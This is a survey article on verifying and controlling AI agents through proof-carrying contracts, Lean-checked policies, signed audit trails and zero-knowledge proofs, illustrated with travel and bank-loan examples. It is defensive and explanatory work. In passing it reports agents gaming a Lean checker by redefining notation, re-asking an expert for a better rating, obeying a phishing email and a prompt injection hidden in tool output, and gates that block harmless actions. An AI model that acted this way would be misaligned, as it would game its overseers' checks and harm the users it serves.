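The Airlock has to form the proof obligation itself, because an agent that wrote its own could choose one that is easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited changes of notation in a system for submitting Lean proofs. Redefining notation can make a difficult statement mean "true", and a checker would then accept a trivial proof of it.

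### The travel contract

In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. Three clauses limit the agent. It may commit to spending at most 2,000 euros in total, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee, which is separate from the travel budget.

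Suppose the agent has booked nothing yet and asks to book the Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8, for the first night at 900 euros. If the booking fails, the records stay as they were and the clauses still hold. If it succeeds, commitments rise from 0 to 900 euros, below 2,000, the passport has not been sent anywhere, and the only hotel booked has a rating above 7. Every outcome satisfies the clauses, so the obligation is true. The proof only has to check each case, after which the Airlock makes the booking.

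Before that, the agent had tried to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. At 260 euros it was well within the budget, but it had no recorded rating. A successful booking would break the third clause, so the obligation was false and had no valid proof. The agent then requested a rating and received a 5. It asked again to try for a higher one and received the same recorded 5.

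Later the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to comply, and the Airlock rejects the call because the recipient isn't the consulate. The Airlock doesn't detect the trick, just as it didn't detect the commission. The agent can't send the passport by another route, because it never receives the passport's contents and every tool that can send the document records the recipient.

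The last tool, settlement, pays the agency. Its model covers only states in which the goal holds, so the agent can prove the first half of the obligation only once it has a visa and confirmed bookings for all three nights. When it claims the 300 euros while the visa is pending, the Airlock rejects the claim. After the consulate grants the visa, the same request succeeds, and the family can't withhold the money. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the control step closes the contract and refunds the family.

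The bank could set up its loan agent in the same way. The Airlock would hold the credit file and the authority to issue an offer. The agent would have to prove that the register shows the applicant's consent before it could read the file. Before paying for an extra credit check, it would have to prove that the cost fits within the spending limit.

### Clauses that need judgement

No formula defines whether a hotel suits a family, so the travel contract uses what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert, a procedure that the parties specify when they sign. In this contract the expert is a particular AI model with a particular prompt, which rates hotels from photographs and reviews, but it could also be a person. The expert's verdict counts as true under the contract, so the clause on hotels refers to the recorded rating, and a proof can use that rating like any other number.

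The bank might use an expert to judge whether an applicant's explanation for a missed payment is reasonable. A proof would then show only that the agent followed the verdict. Fixing the expert in advance stops the agent from looking for a more lenient judge, and recording each verdict stops it from asking repeatedly until it gets the answer it wants. The verdict can still be wrong, for example if an applicant writes an explanation to please the model, as a hotel might with its description. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties test an expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases before they sign, and specify what evidence it will see.

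### The commitment and completion guarantees

The commitment guarantee is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, for any sequence of requests and attempted proofs. The argument is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses. An operation that begins in such a state passes only through states that satisfy them, so the next operation also begins in one. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

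- The checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
- Each tool model includes every state that the real tool can produce.
- The control step starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and keeps them true between calls.
- The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked.

The guarantee extends to every agent under a further assumption called isolation, which means that the agent can affect the protected system only through calls that the Airlock runs. If the bank's agent also had its own password to the credit database, it could read files without proving anything. Isolation doesn't by itself control who else sees the data. An agent that runs on another company's servers sends that company whatever it reads, even if every tool call carries a proof.

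Under the completion guarantee, a contract ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts because its opening conditions aren't met, it is settled from a state in which the goal holds, or the control step terminates it for an agreed reason. If there is a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. Ciliberto and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent will find a hotel, or that a payment company will finish a transfer. Both guarantees are also about the state that the Airlock records, and applying them to the world requires further assumptions.

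Ciliberto and colleagues wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean 4 and published them with their code, so a checker can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Establishing whether a booking service behaves as its model predicts requires other evidence. The published theory also covers only one agent under one contract.

### When permitted steps form a forbidden sequence

Some rules apply to a series of actions, so checking each action separately isn't enough. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) proves this with a limit on database queries. A policy allows a user at most five queries to a protected table within a certain period, and each query is permissible by itself if the user has logged in. If a logged-in user makes six queries in that period, each one passes the individual check, but together they exceed the limit.

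The second example involves share purchases. No single order may raise a portfolio's exposure to one industry by more than 10 percentage points, and total exposure to that industry may not exceed 20%. Three orders of 10 points each are within the limit for a single order, but the third takes the total to 30%.

They conclude that the object needing a certificate is the trace. In their scheme this includes a plan that the agent submits before acting, with the intended steps, the evidence and any approvals. They set out four axioms:

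1. A policy determines a set of permissible traces.
2. Certification is sound, so every certified trace is in that set.
3. The system executes a trace only if it has been certified.
4. What actually happens matches the certified plan, or the system stops, reverses the action or calls for help before doing anything irreversible. Any trace that matches a permissible plan is itself permissible.

The safety theorem follows in two steps. Any trace the system executes has a certificate, by axiom 3, and any trace with a certificate is permissible, by axiom 2. Adding axiom 4 extends the conclusion from the plan to what the agent does. At the bank, this would catch an agent that obtained a loan officer's approval for 10,000 euros and then issued an offer for 15,000.

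The proof is short because the axioms assume the hard part. Axiom 2 assumes a certifier that never makes a mistake, and Liu Yanglet and colleagues don't build one. Their theorem is more useful as a list of what a builder has to supply. For example, the certifier needs memory, because it can't enforce a limit of five queries without a count of the earlier ones. Proof-Carrying Contracts provide this memory by including the relevant history in the state. After five queries, the obligation for a sixth would require 5 + 1 ≤ 5, which is false.

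The bank's rule on approval rates also depends on history, and enforcing it at every moment can block a justified refusal. Suppose the agent has approved 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 55 of 100 in the other, a gap of exactly the 5 points allowed. If it refuses the next applicant from the second group, that group's rate falls to about 54.5% and the gap exceeds the limit. The refusal therefore can't be certified, even if the applicant clearly can't repay. The bank would have to send the case to a loan officer or measure the gap over a longer period.

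### Rule engines that decide each call

A more familiar design requires no proof from the agent. A rule engine checks a description of the proposed action against a list of rules. The software company Oracle describes one for an assistant that tidies up cloud computing resources. One rule forbids deleting a production machine (one in live use) without an approved change request. The engine receives facts such as the type of machine, who made the request and whether there is an approval, then returns ALLOW or DENY along with the rule it applied. Oracle notes that this doesn't prove anything about the AI model, and that the result depends on the quality of the rules and the accuracy of the facts.

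A rule engine can enforce only rules that a program can decide at the time of each action, so the person who writes them has to work out in advance which actions are safe. For the travel budget, a rule might allow at most 600 euros a night. That keeps three nights within 1,800 euros, but the engine would reject a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, even though the total of 1,900 also fits the budget. Under a Proof-Carrying Contract, the agent can choose that plan and justify each booking as it comes. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their obligation is the most permissive safe test, given the tool models and what the agent can see. They also prove that if no program can decide all of a contract's obligations, every safe rule engine rejects some call that meets its obligation.

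That advantage matters less for simple conditions. An engine can test exactly whether the register shows consent or whether a payment fits the remaining budget, without requiring a proof. The engine might contain errors, but its designers can verify it once. *LEANGUARD* (2026) takes this approach. Its policies are written in Lean 4, and a decision procedure that its designers have proved correct accepts or denies each tool call.

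### Lean checks for financial agents

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes a similar gate for banks and trading firms, called the Lean-Agent Protocol. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as "no trade may exceed 10% of the capital available that day." Aristotle, an AI model from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean 4. When an agent proposes a trade, the system turns "this trade satisfies the rules" into a mathematical statement and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the trade goes ahead.

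The protocol also addresses refusals of credit, for which US law requires specific reasons. If a loan fails a rule that debt payments must be below 43% of income, another AI model would turn the failed condition into a notice in plain language. This works when the rule compares two numbers, because failure shows that the condition is false. With a harder rule, the system might have failed to find a proof even though the applicant met the condition, and a notice that they had broken the rule would be wrong.

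The weak point is the translation into Lean. Lean rejects badly formed rules and invalid proofs, and Aristotle can use the error messages to repair them. But Lean would accept a rule that mistakenly refers to a week's capital instead of a day's. Rashie and Rashi acknowledge that an attacker could get Aristotle to represent a restricted action by the symbol for a permitted one, and Lean would then verify the violation as compliant. As defences, they propose a fixed table linking financial terms to symbols and a trial period in which people compare the system's verdicts with their own before it can block anything. Given this weakness, their claim that firms would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" is not justified.

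### Proofs attached to answers

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the idea to an AI system's answers as well as its actions. In their scheme, proof-carrying output, a named authority publishes a rule φ that a program can evaluate. An answer y complies with the rule for signed inputs x exactly when φ(x, y) = 1. For a tax return, x would be the signed income documents and y the tax due. The AI system supplies a proof that y complies, and the person or company relying on the answer has an independent program check the proof. Before acting, the person or company records a commitment to the answer, the proof and the version of the checker, so that an auditor can later establish what they relied on.

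Avni and colleagues suggest that regulators publish small language models trained to write proofs for their rules. The scheme does not cover free prose, and it does not check whether the inputs are genuine or the rule is correct. A proof attached to a loan decision would therefore show that the bank applied its lending rule to the figures in the file, but not that the figures were true. Gabbay uses similar certificates but translates the policy into statements about polynomials, which suit cryptographic proofs.

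### What has been tested

Most of these designs rest on theorems or small demonstrations. Two from November 2026 include experiments on AI agents, and both use policies for ordinary customer service.

*Soteria* (2026) combines plans verified in advance with checks while the agent acts. Its designers tested it with four language models on three sets of tasks: airline customer service, retail customer service, and 43 long tasks from the 108 in Toolathlon. They compared it with four alternatives: an agent with written instructions but no enforcement, a language model that judged each action, a rule-based monitor, and a system that checks behavioural contracts as the agent runs. Turning the policy documents for each set into formal specifications took only a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated output. But when the designers later audited the results, they found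 that they had encoded some policies wrongly and left others out, so the system had been enforcing the wrong rules until then.

*LEANGUARD* measures how often small language models make tool calls that break policy, and sorts the violations into five categories. In one retail example, an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's output. The unguarded agent obeys it and charges a price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer. With *LEANGUARD*, the call fails because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the account. The agent then asks the customer, and the corrected call goes through.

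| Proposal | What lets an action run | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Carrying Contracts (Ciliberto and colleagues) | The agent's proof for that call | Theorems formalised in Lean 4 |
| Certified traces (Liu Yanglet and colleagues) | A certificate for the planned trace | Theorems |
| Lean-Agent Protocol (Rashie and Rashi) | A Lean proof that the action satisfies translated rules | A design with published code |
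| Proof-carrying output (Avni and colleagues) | A proof that the answer satisfies a published rule | Working examples for tax, driverless cars and recommendations |
| Rule engine (Oracle) | The engine's decision | A conceptual design |
| *LEANGUARD* | A decision procedure proved correct | Experiments with small language models |
| *Soteria* | A verified plan and checks during the run | Experiments with four models on three sets of tasks |

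Ciliberto and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that a malicious agent will never get past the Airlock, which no experiment could show. But their theorems would also hold for an agent that never found a proof and so never booked a hotel. They propose experiments to measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time and what the whole system costs.

### Cost, delay and the refusal of harmless actions

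Proving every action may take more effort than the action justifies. Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose that the evidence required should depend on the risk, with six levels ranging from a simple log entry for an action with no outside effect to review by people or a regulator for one that could cause widespread harm. A loan decision would probably fall on the second-highest level, for regulated or irreversible actions, which requires evidence of authority, policy compliance and risk checks. At many levels the evidence is not a mathematical proof and may include a signed approval, so the term "certified trace" can cover guarantees of very different strength.

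Ciliberto and colleagues would reduce the work of proving by reusing earlier proofs. The designers of a payment tool can prove once that it never charges more than the stated amount, and every later budget proof can use that result. Many obligations then require only addition, as in the Hotel Aurora example. Others may be very hard, and no general procedure can settle every statement expressible in the contract language. The agent can send the hard ones to a separate AI prover, though it is unknown how often a real agent would need one.

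Delay causes a different problem, because the facts may change while the agent looks for a proof. Rashie and Rashi respond that checks are fast, citing a figure of 5 microseconds each. That figure comes from Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, and is the average time to evaluate an access request against a model written in Lean. It doesn't measure how long it takes to prove that a loan or a trade complies with financial regulations.

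Ciliberto and colleagues instead require the proof to account for the delay. The agent states how many control steps may pass before its call runs, and proves that the call would still be safe after any changes the models allow in that time. If the proof arrives too late, the Airlock discards the request. Allowing more steps gives the agent more time but makes the statement harder to prove, because more can change.

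Some clauses can't be proved however short the allowance is. Suppose the bank's clause requires the applicant's consent to be in force at every moment. The applicant can withdraw consent at any time, so an accurate tool model must include withdrawal during the call, and every call then has a possible outcome that breaks the clause. The bank would have to replace it with a provable clause that protects the applicant less, perhaps one requiring that the register showed consent when the agent opened the file.

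The third objection is that the gate will refuse harmless actions. Liu Yanglet and colleagues give a formula for how often this happens. If the certifier is sound, the share of proposed traces that can run is

y = 1 − g − m

where g is the share that are impermissible and m is the share that are permissible but fail to get a certificate. If 10 of every 100 proposed loan decisions break the rules and another 15 are proper but lack a proof, 75 go ahead. A safety record that reported no violations would leave out the 15 applicants whose proper decisions never went through.

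After denying a call, *LEANGUARD* can search for a similar one that preserves the user's intention and return it with a proof that the policy allows it. This works better for a refund that lacks a confirmation than for a loan, where a smaller offer that passes the rules might not be what the applicant wants. Liu Yanglet and colleagues let their certifier pass a case to a person or a stronger certifier instead of answering yes or no. The bank could give its agent a tool for referring applications to a loan officer and make its use always easy to justify, so that an agent without a proof for either approval or refusal could still refer the application. The applicant would wait longer, and the bank would need enough loan officers to handle the cases.

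## Signed records and cryptographic proofs of actions

The Airlock and similar gates check an action just before it runs. Months later, an auditor or a rejected applicant has only the records the bank kept. Those records might support three different claims: that somebody signed a statement, that events happened in a certain order, or that an action satisfied a condition.

It's easy to mistake evidence of one of these claims for evidence of another. Suppose the bank produces a loan officer's signed approval and the agent's offer to the applicant. The signature may be genuine even though the officer signed the day after the offer went out. The officer may have signed before the offer, but for a smaller loan. Or the amounts may match even though the signer had no authority to approve loans.

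### Signed statements as premises

To sign a message digitally, a person computes a value from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. Whether the message is true, and whether the signer had any authority, are separate matters. Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, dealt with authority by building a logic in which signed statements become premises of a proof. Its statements have the form "A says F", where A is a person, machine or organisation and F is a formula. Two definitions do much of the work:

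A controls F: (A says F) ⟹ F

A speaksfor B: for every F, (A says F) ⟹ (B says F)

If A controls F, then F follows whenever A says it. If A speaks for B, then B says everything that A says.

In Appel and Felten's example, a file server decides whether to let somebody read a file. The bank's payment server could reason in the same way. It starts from three assumptions:

- A1: The personnel office controls statements about which key belongs to which employee.
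- A2: Key 1 belongs to the personnel office.
- A3: Ruiz, a loan officer, controls "pay out loan 52".

The agent sends two signed messages. S1 is "pay out loan 52", signed with key 2. S2 is "key 2 belongs to Ruiz", signed with key 1. It also sends this proof:

1. The personnel office says that key 2 belongs to Ruiz, from A2 and S2
2. Key 2 belongs to Ruiz, from A1 and line 1
3. Ruiz says "pay out loan 52", from line 2 and S1
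4. Pay out loan 52, from A3 and line 3

The server checks the two signatures and the four steps, then pays. As in proof-carrying code, the requester has to find the proof. Appel and Felten chose this arrangement because their logic is so expressive that no algorithm can find a proof of every true statement in it. That expressiveness also lets organisations define their own terms and send the definitions along with the proof, so the server needs to know only the basic rules. But the server must reveal the relevant part of its policy, since nobody can build a proof from unknown assumptions.

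Statements can also expire. If Ruiz says "if it is before noon, pay out loan 52", the statement has no effect after noon. Alternatively, Ruiz can say "pay out loan 52 unless I have revoked this" and regularly sign a short-lived list of revoked statements. If each list expires sooner, revocations take effect sooner, but Ruiz has to issue new lists more often.

The two definitions give an AI agent very different powers. If Ruiz signs a statement that the agent speaks for Ruiz, the agent can exercise every right that Ruiz has. If the server assumes only that the agent controls "order a credit check for loan 52", the agent can order only that check.

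"Controls" suits permissions better than facts. If Ruiz has the authority to release a loan, Ruiz releases it by saying so, but a credit bureau's statement that an applicant has never missed a payment doesn't make it true. A server that assumes the bureau controls this statement is trusting the bureau, and the resulting proof is valid even if the bureau is wrong.

### Records of events and their order

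A signature doesn't prove when something happened, because the signer can write any date in the message. To establish the order of events, a recorder can include in each entry a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short value computed from data so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. If someone later alters, removes or swaps an entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches.

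Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, combine a chain of this kind with permissions. Their contract lists what an agent may do and for how long. A gateway signs a decision to allow or deny each action that would have an effect, and a separate component carries out the allowed ones. A validator then reads the trace and checks that:

- the run began with an approval under a contract that was in force
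- every action with an effect has a signed decision allowing that kind of action
- nothing that followed from a denied request had an effect
- each entry contains the previous entry's hash and has the recorder's signature
- the recorded software versions, policy and inputs match the hashes in the trace.

The system issues a certificate only if all five conditions hold. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. Rhodes and Kang tried 10,000 times to bypass the gateway and 10,000 times to alter traces, and the validator rejected every attempt.

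This certificate proves compliance only with the permissions that the gateway granted. The validator checks that the gateway signed a decision to allow the action, but doesn't recheck whether the policy justified that decision. Rhodes and Kang point out that if a contract authorises harmful actions, a harmful run will pass. For example, a bank whose contract permits "issue loan offers" would get certificates for unfair offers too.

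They also bound the chance that an attacker gets the validator to accept a run that broke one of the guarantees:

chance ≤ negligible + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

The negligible part covers forged signatures and different data producing the same hash. Cryptography does not reduce the other three terms, which are the chances that an effect never reached the record (ε₁), that the agent used an undeclared input (ε₂), and that the recorder's clock went wrong (ε₃). The bank could reduce ε₁ by giving only one component the credentials to make changes and having it record each change before making it.

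The bound also assumes that nobody misuses the recorder's key. Whoever holds that key can rewrite an old entry and recompute every later one. If the bank runs its own recorder, an outsider has to trust the bank not to do this.

A timestamp from an outside authority makes such rewriting harder, because the authority signs a hash of the record together with the time. *Certificate of Action*, a 2026 proposal for AI agents in legal work, uses these timestamps and other existing infrastructure for electronic signatures. Its certificate ties a decision to the agent's reasoning context, the policy limits and the agent's authority at the moment of acting. It is meant to help people who contest or rely on an agent's decision by preserving evidence for a later judgement, but it doesn't itself prove compliance. A signature on the recorded reasoning can show which reasons the agent gave, but not whether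 those reasons produced the decision.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) also mostly preserves evidence, although its name recalls proof-carrying code. The "proof" is a bundle of records that a reviewer can replay, and Wang leaves stronger cryptographic verification to future work. The system adds to the bundle at five checkpoints: when it decides whether an action may go ahead, when it opens a record for the action, when it notes what the agent assumed, when a person approves, and when the outcome is known. It also keeps a bundle for each blocked action, which would matter to an applicant whose request never went through.

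Wang also records whether an approval could have stopped the action, which a log containing only the word "approved" would not show. In some systems the agent cannot act until a person approves, but in others the records arrive only after the agent has acted, so an approval could not have prevented the action.

Wang tested the design on 96 traces from four kinds of agent software. On average, the records contained only about 52% of the expected receipts, because some of the software reports little until an action is over. When Wang removed the part that protects records from tampering, the system made the same decisions about which actions to allow, but its records were no longer stable.

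A signed record doesn't show whether the agent or a person using the agent's key took the action. Grigor, Schroeder de Witt and Martinovic, in *Proofs of Autonomy* (2025), tie each action to a trace of the agent's run, using verifiable transcripts of its encrypted web connections. For a cryptocurrency-trading agent, verification took under two seconds per interaction after the initial setup.

### Turning a condition into a polynomial

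To prove cryptographically that an action satisfies a condition, one first has to turn the condition into arithmetic. Gabbay translates each logical formula into a polynomial that is zero when the formula is true and positive when it is false:

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| a = b | (a − b)² |
| F and G | F + G |
| F or G | F × G |
| F holds for every entry in a list | the sum of F over the entries |
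| a is below a limit | 0 if it is, 1 if it isn't |

The rules work because no value is negative. A sum of non-negative values is zero only if all of them are zero, and a product is zero only if at least one of them is.

Suppose the bank's agent may send an applicant's file only to recipient 7, the credit bureau, and only for purpose 3 (checking identity) or purpose 4 (assessing credit). With r for the recipient and p for the purpose, the condition "r = 7, and p = 3 or p = 4" becomes

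(r − 7)² + (p − 3)²(p − 4)²

For r = 7 and p = 4, this is 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the action complies. If the agent instead sends the file for purpose 5, marketing, the value is 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, and the action fails. The size of a positive value doesn't measure how serious the breach is, so purpose 6, which would give 36, isn't a worse breach than purpose 5.

The squares are needed to keep the two errors from cancelling out. Without them, the expression would be (r − 7) + (p − 3)(p − 4), which is −2 + 2 = 0 when r = 5 and p = 5. Sending the file to the wrong recipient for the wrong purpose would then pass.

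Gabbay's method also covers calculations with many steps, by requiring a table in which each row points to the row it depends on. To show that 2² = 4, the table also needs rows for 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2. A table with only the last row fails, even though that row is true, because it omits the steps that lead to the result. The bank could prove a repayment schedule this way, with each month's balance pointing to the previous month's.

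### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

Anyone who knows r and p can evaluate the polynomial quickly without cryptography. Cryptographic proofs are useful when some values are private, or when there are too many for the checker to go through. The prover commits to the values and then answers questions about the polynomials at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so a random point almost always exposes a false claim. A proof is succinct if it is short and quick to check compared with the calculation behind it, and zero-knowledge if it keeps the private values hidden.

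Unlike a proof in Lean, a cryptographic proof leaves a tiny chance that a false claim passes verification. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates this chance as 2⁻¹⁰³, about one in 10³¹, for a recent system.

A certificate in Gabbay's scheme names the policy, the action and the public data, identifies the approved settings for checking, and contains the proof. It establishes that

∃w R(pub, w) = 0

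where pub is the public data, w is the private data and R is the polynomial for this policy and action. For a loan, pub might contain the amount and w the applicant's income. But the formula requires only that some w exists. If R contains nothing except "the income is above 30,000 euros", an agent can make up an income of 50,000 and prove the statement honestly. R must therefore also require that w matches a file signed by the bureau, or a commitment the bank made earlier. A proof about private data needs a signature or commitment to tie it to a particular person's file.

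### The cost of proving what a model computed

A condition on a single action may need only a few short polynomials, though Gabbay has not yet measured how much computation this takes. Proving that a particular AI model produced an answer takes far more computation, because the proof has to cover every multiplication in the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users might want such a proof because a company that routes requests between models could secretly substitute a cheaper one.

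Proving has become much faster since 2024. Solberg's system, Sable, is 40 to 64 times as fast per parameter and token as zkLLM, a system from that year. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it reads and writes.) For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, Sable proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. It isn't zero-knowledge, so Solberg recommends it for models whose parameters are already public.

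FlashProve, Anthropic's system, hides the model's parameters. According to Solberg, it has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, at 111 tokens per second on one processor, with proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, each proof checks only one token of the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment needs to process the same input.

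Spending a few cents and a couple of minutes on a proof is practical for a loan decision, but not for every message in a busy chat service. The bigger problem for the bank is that both systems prove the output of a modified model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, which can give different results on different hardware, while these proofs need exact whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at about 14% of positions. The proof therefore covers the bank's decision only if the bank made it with the whole-number version.

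Song avoids this by leaving the bank's usual model in place and checking random samples of its work. If half the work is wrong, ten random samples all miss the problem about once in a thousand times, and Song's main setting uses 315 samples. The guarantee is weaker, though, because at the default thresholds a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as swapping in a smaller model, affects nearly all of the computation and gets caught.

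Even a complete zero-knowledge proof of a model's computation shows only that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. The proof would be valid even if the model refused every applicant over 60. Researchers have also used zero-knowledge proofs for claims about training data and fairness, but each of these claims needs its own condition in the proof.

### False inputs

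*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the integrity of a computation from the integrity of its data. Cryptographic tools can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Song likewise notes that *FlashProve-Next* doesn't guarantee that the outputs of outside tools are true.

Suppose the credit bureau has merged the files of two people with the same name, so the bank's applicant appears to have the other person's debts. The bureau's signature is genuine, the trace shows that the agent read the file before it decided, and the polynomial for "refuse if debts exceed the limit" equals zero. The bank can prove all of this, but it has still refused the applicant because of someone else's debts. The record does help the applicant, because the bank can't later deny which figure it used, and the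 applicant can take that figure back to the bureau.

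## Proving where data came from

The bank that refused an applicant over a namesake's debts could still prove which bureau had issued the file. An auditor might also ask what data the agent's model was trained on, and someone who receives a letter or chart from the bank might ask whether the bank's system really produced it. Each of these questions needs its own evidence, since an agent that reads only files from a named bureau can still run on a model trained on stolen records.

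### From the credit bureau to the agent's input

Suppose the bureau issues a file f, and an import program at the bank extracts the income and debts from it. The agent reads the result, x. Each party that handles the data signs a record containing the loan number, the time, a hash of what it received and a hash of what it passed on. With H for the hash function, the chain for one loan looks like this:

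| Record | Signer | Received | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Credit bureau | – | H(f) |
| 1 | Bank's import program | H(f) | H(x) |
| 2 | Agent's recorder | H(x) | H(x) |

If inᵢ and outᵢ are the two hashes in record i, and n is the number of the last record, the bank can define "x came from a named bureau" as follows:

- The signer of record 0 is on the bank's list of bureaus.
- Every signature matches its signer's key.
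- inᵢ = outᵢ₋₁ for every i from 1 to n.
- outₙ = H(x), where x is what the agent read.
- All the records have the same loan number, and record 0 is recent enough.

The chain breaks if somebody substitutes another person's file g, because H(g) doesn't match the bureau's record, or if somebody edits the debts after the import. But the import program's signature shows only that it passed on x after receiving f, so the program could still have copied a figure wrongly. To check that the program turns f into x, the auditor can rerun it on f, or the bank can supply an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof.

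Many sources don't sign their data. As Allen and colleagues explain, an encrypted web connection protects data with a key that the website and the user share, so a user could forge a page and nobody else could tell. They describe three ways to address this. Secure hardware can fetch the page and attest to the result. The user and a verifier can each hold part of the key during the connection, so the user can't forge anything. The verifier can also relay the traffic, which is more efficient but open to attacks on the network. An applicant could then prove that a particular bank's website gives their credit score as over 700, without revealing the rest of the page.

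A complete chain doesn't guarantee that the file is accurate, as the merged file showed, or that the bureau collected the data lawfully. A bureau's signature is just as valid on improperly obtained data.

The chain also doesn't show that x was the only input the agent used. The agent might have searched the web for the applicant's name, for example. To rule that out, the bank has to control and record every channel through which data can reach the agent, much as Proof-Carrying Contracts assume that an agent can act only through the Airlock. Even then, the agent's decision also depends on its model's training data, which no list of inputs for one loan includes.

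### Proving every training step

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. In the simplest version, step t takes a small batch of examples Bₜ from the dataset and computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ, Bₜ)

where wₜ stands for the current parameters, g for the direction in which the error on the batch grows fastest, and η for the size of the step. A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that somebody carried out this calculation correctly, without revealing the data or the parameters:

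1. The trainer commits to the dataset and the starting parameters.
2. For each step, the trainer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the new parameters follow from the old ones.
3. The trainer commits to the new parameters, which become the starting point for the next step.
4. The trainer merges each proof with the earlier ones, so that a single short proof covers the whole run.

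Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built a system of this kind, called Kaizen, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They tested it on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 examples. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training lasted. Producing the proof takes 22 minutes per training step, so a 10,000-step run would need about five months of proving.

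In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) quote a later figure for Kaizen of about 15 minutes per step, plus nearly 4 minutes for the commitment. They consider the approach impractical for large language models. But the time needed depends heavily on the design. *zkDL* (2023) took less than a second per step for another network with 10 million parameters.

The bank may not need a neural network to score loans. Lenders often use XGBoost, a program that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, prove the relation

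C_M = Com(M), C_D = Com(D), M = Train(D)

where M is the model, D the dataset, Com a commitment and Train the published training procedure. They don't repeat the training inside the proof. Because the trees already exist, it is enough to check that each question in each tree is the best one the procedure could have chosen for the committed data. For 100 trees and a dataset of about 30,000 credit-card customers, the proof took about 22 minutes over a fast network, and the two sides exchanged 61 gigabytes. The model was within 1% of ordinary XGBoost in accuracy. However, the verifier has to take part while the proof is being made, so the bank can't simply file it for a later auditor.

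Since the work of proving training usually grows with the number of training steps, some researchers prove something about the finished model instead. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that the model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. Liang and colleagues have the trainer commit to a model before an auditor chooses test examples, and then prove how well the model does on them. They estimate that this proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. That is far faster than proving the training, but the proof doesn't use the training data.

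A proof of every training step shows that M came from D, but not where D came from, because D is whatever dataset the trainer committed to. To show that D came from approved sources, the trainer also has to link the commitment to signatures like the bureau's.

### Binding a model to a signed dataset

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, start from the signature and leave out the training steps. In their main example, a hospital approves a dataset for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. The hospital signs the dataset's metadata, which include a hash of the contents and a description such as "cancer, female, over 65". A company fine-tunes a model with parameters W₀ and gets new parameters W. For each layer of the model, it then computes

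ΔW = W − W₀

B = ΔW · v

Here v is a list of unpredictable numbers derived from secret values in the company's commitments to the metadata and signature. B is the sum of the products of matching entries in ΔW and v, and works as a fingerprint of the change. With each answer from the model, the company proves that:

- the hospital signed the metadata
- it derived v correctly and computed B from ΔW and v
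- ΔW is the difference between W and W₀
- a published hash combines the commitment to the metadata with the user's question and the model's answer.

None of the four statements requires W to be the result of training on the signed dataset, so they don't support the guarantee Namazi and colleagues describe, that the model "could not have reached its state without exposure" to the claimed data.

A model with two parameters shows the problem. Let W₀ = (2, 5) and v = (4, 7). If training on the hospital's data gives W = (3, 4), then ΔW = (1, −1) and B = 4 − 7 = −3. If the company instead trains on something else and gets W = (6, 5), then ΔW = (4, 0) and B = 16. Both calculations are correct, so both models pass. A company that holds a signed dataset can therefore attach the dataset's signature to a model that was never trained on it.

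The security theorem has the same limit. It defines a forgery as a proof that contains a signature on metadata the hospital never signed. A proof that cites an invented dataset fails, but one that cites a genuine dataset the company didn't use doesn't count as a forgery. The proof also doesn't establish that W produced the answer, since the last statement only hashes the question and answer together. ZKPROV proves an association between a signed dataset, a model and an answer, and it relies on the hospital to sign only genuine datasets. Namazi and colleagues suggest adding Kaizen to prove the training and another system to prove that W produced the answer.

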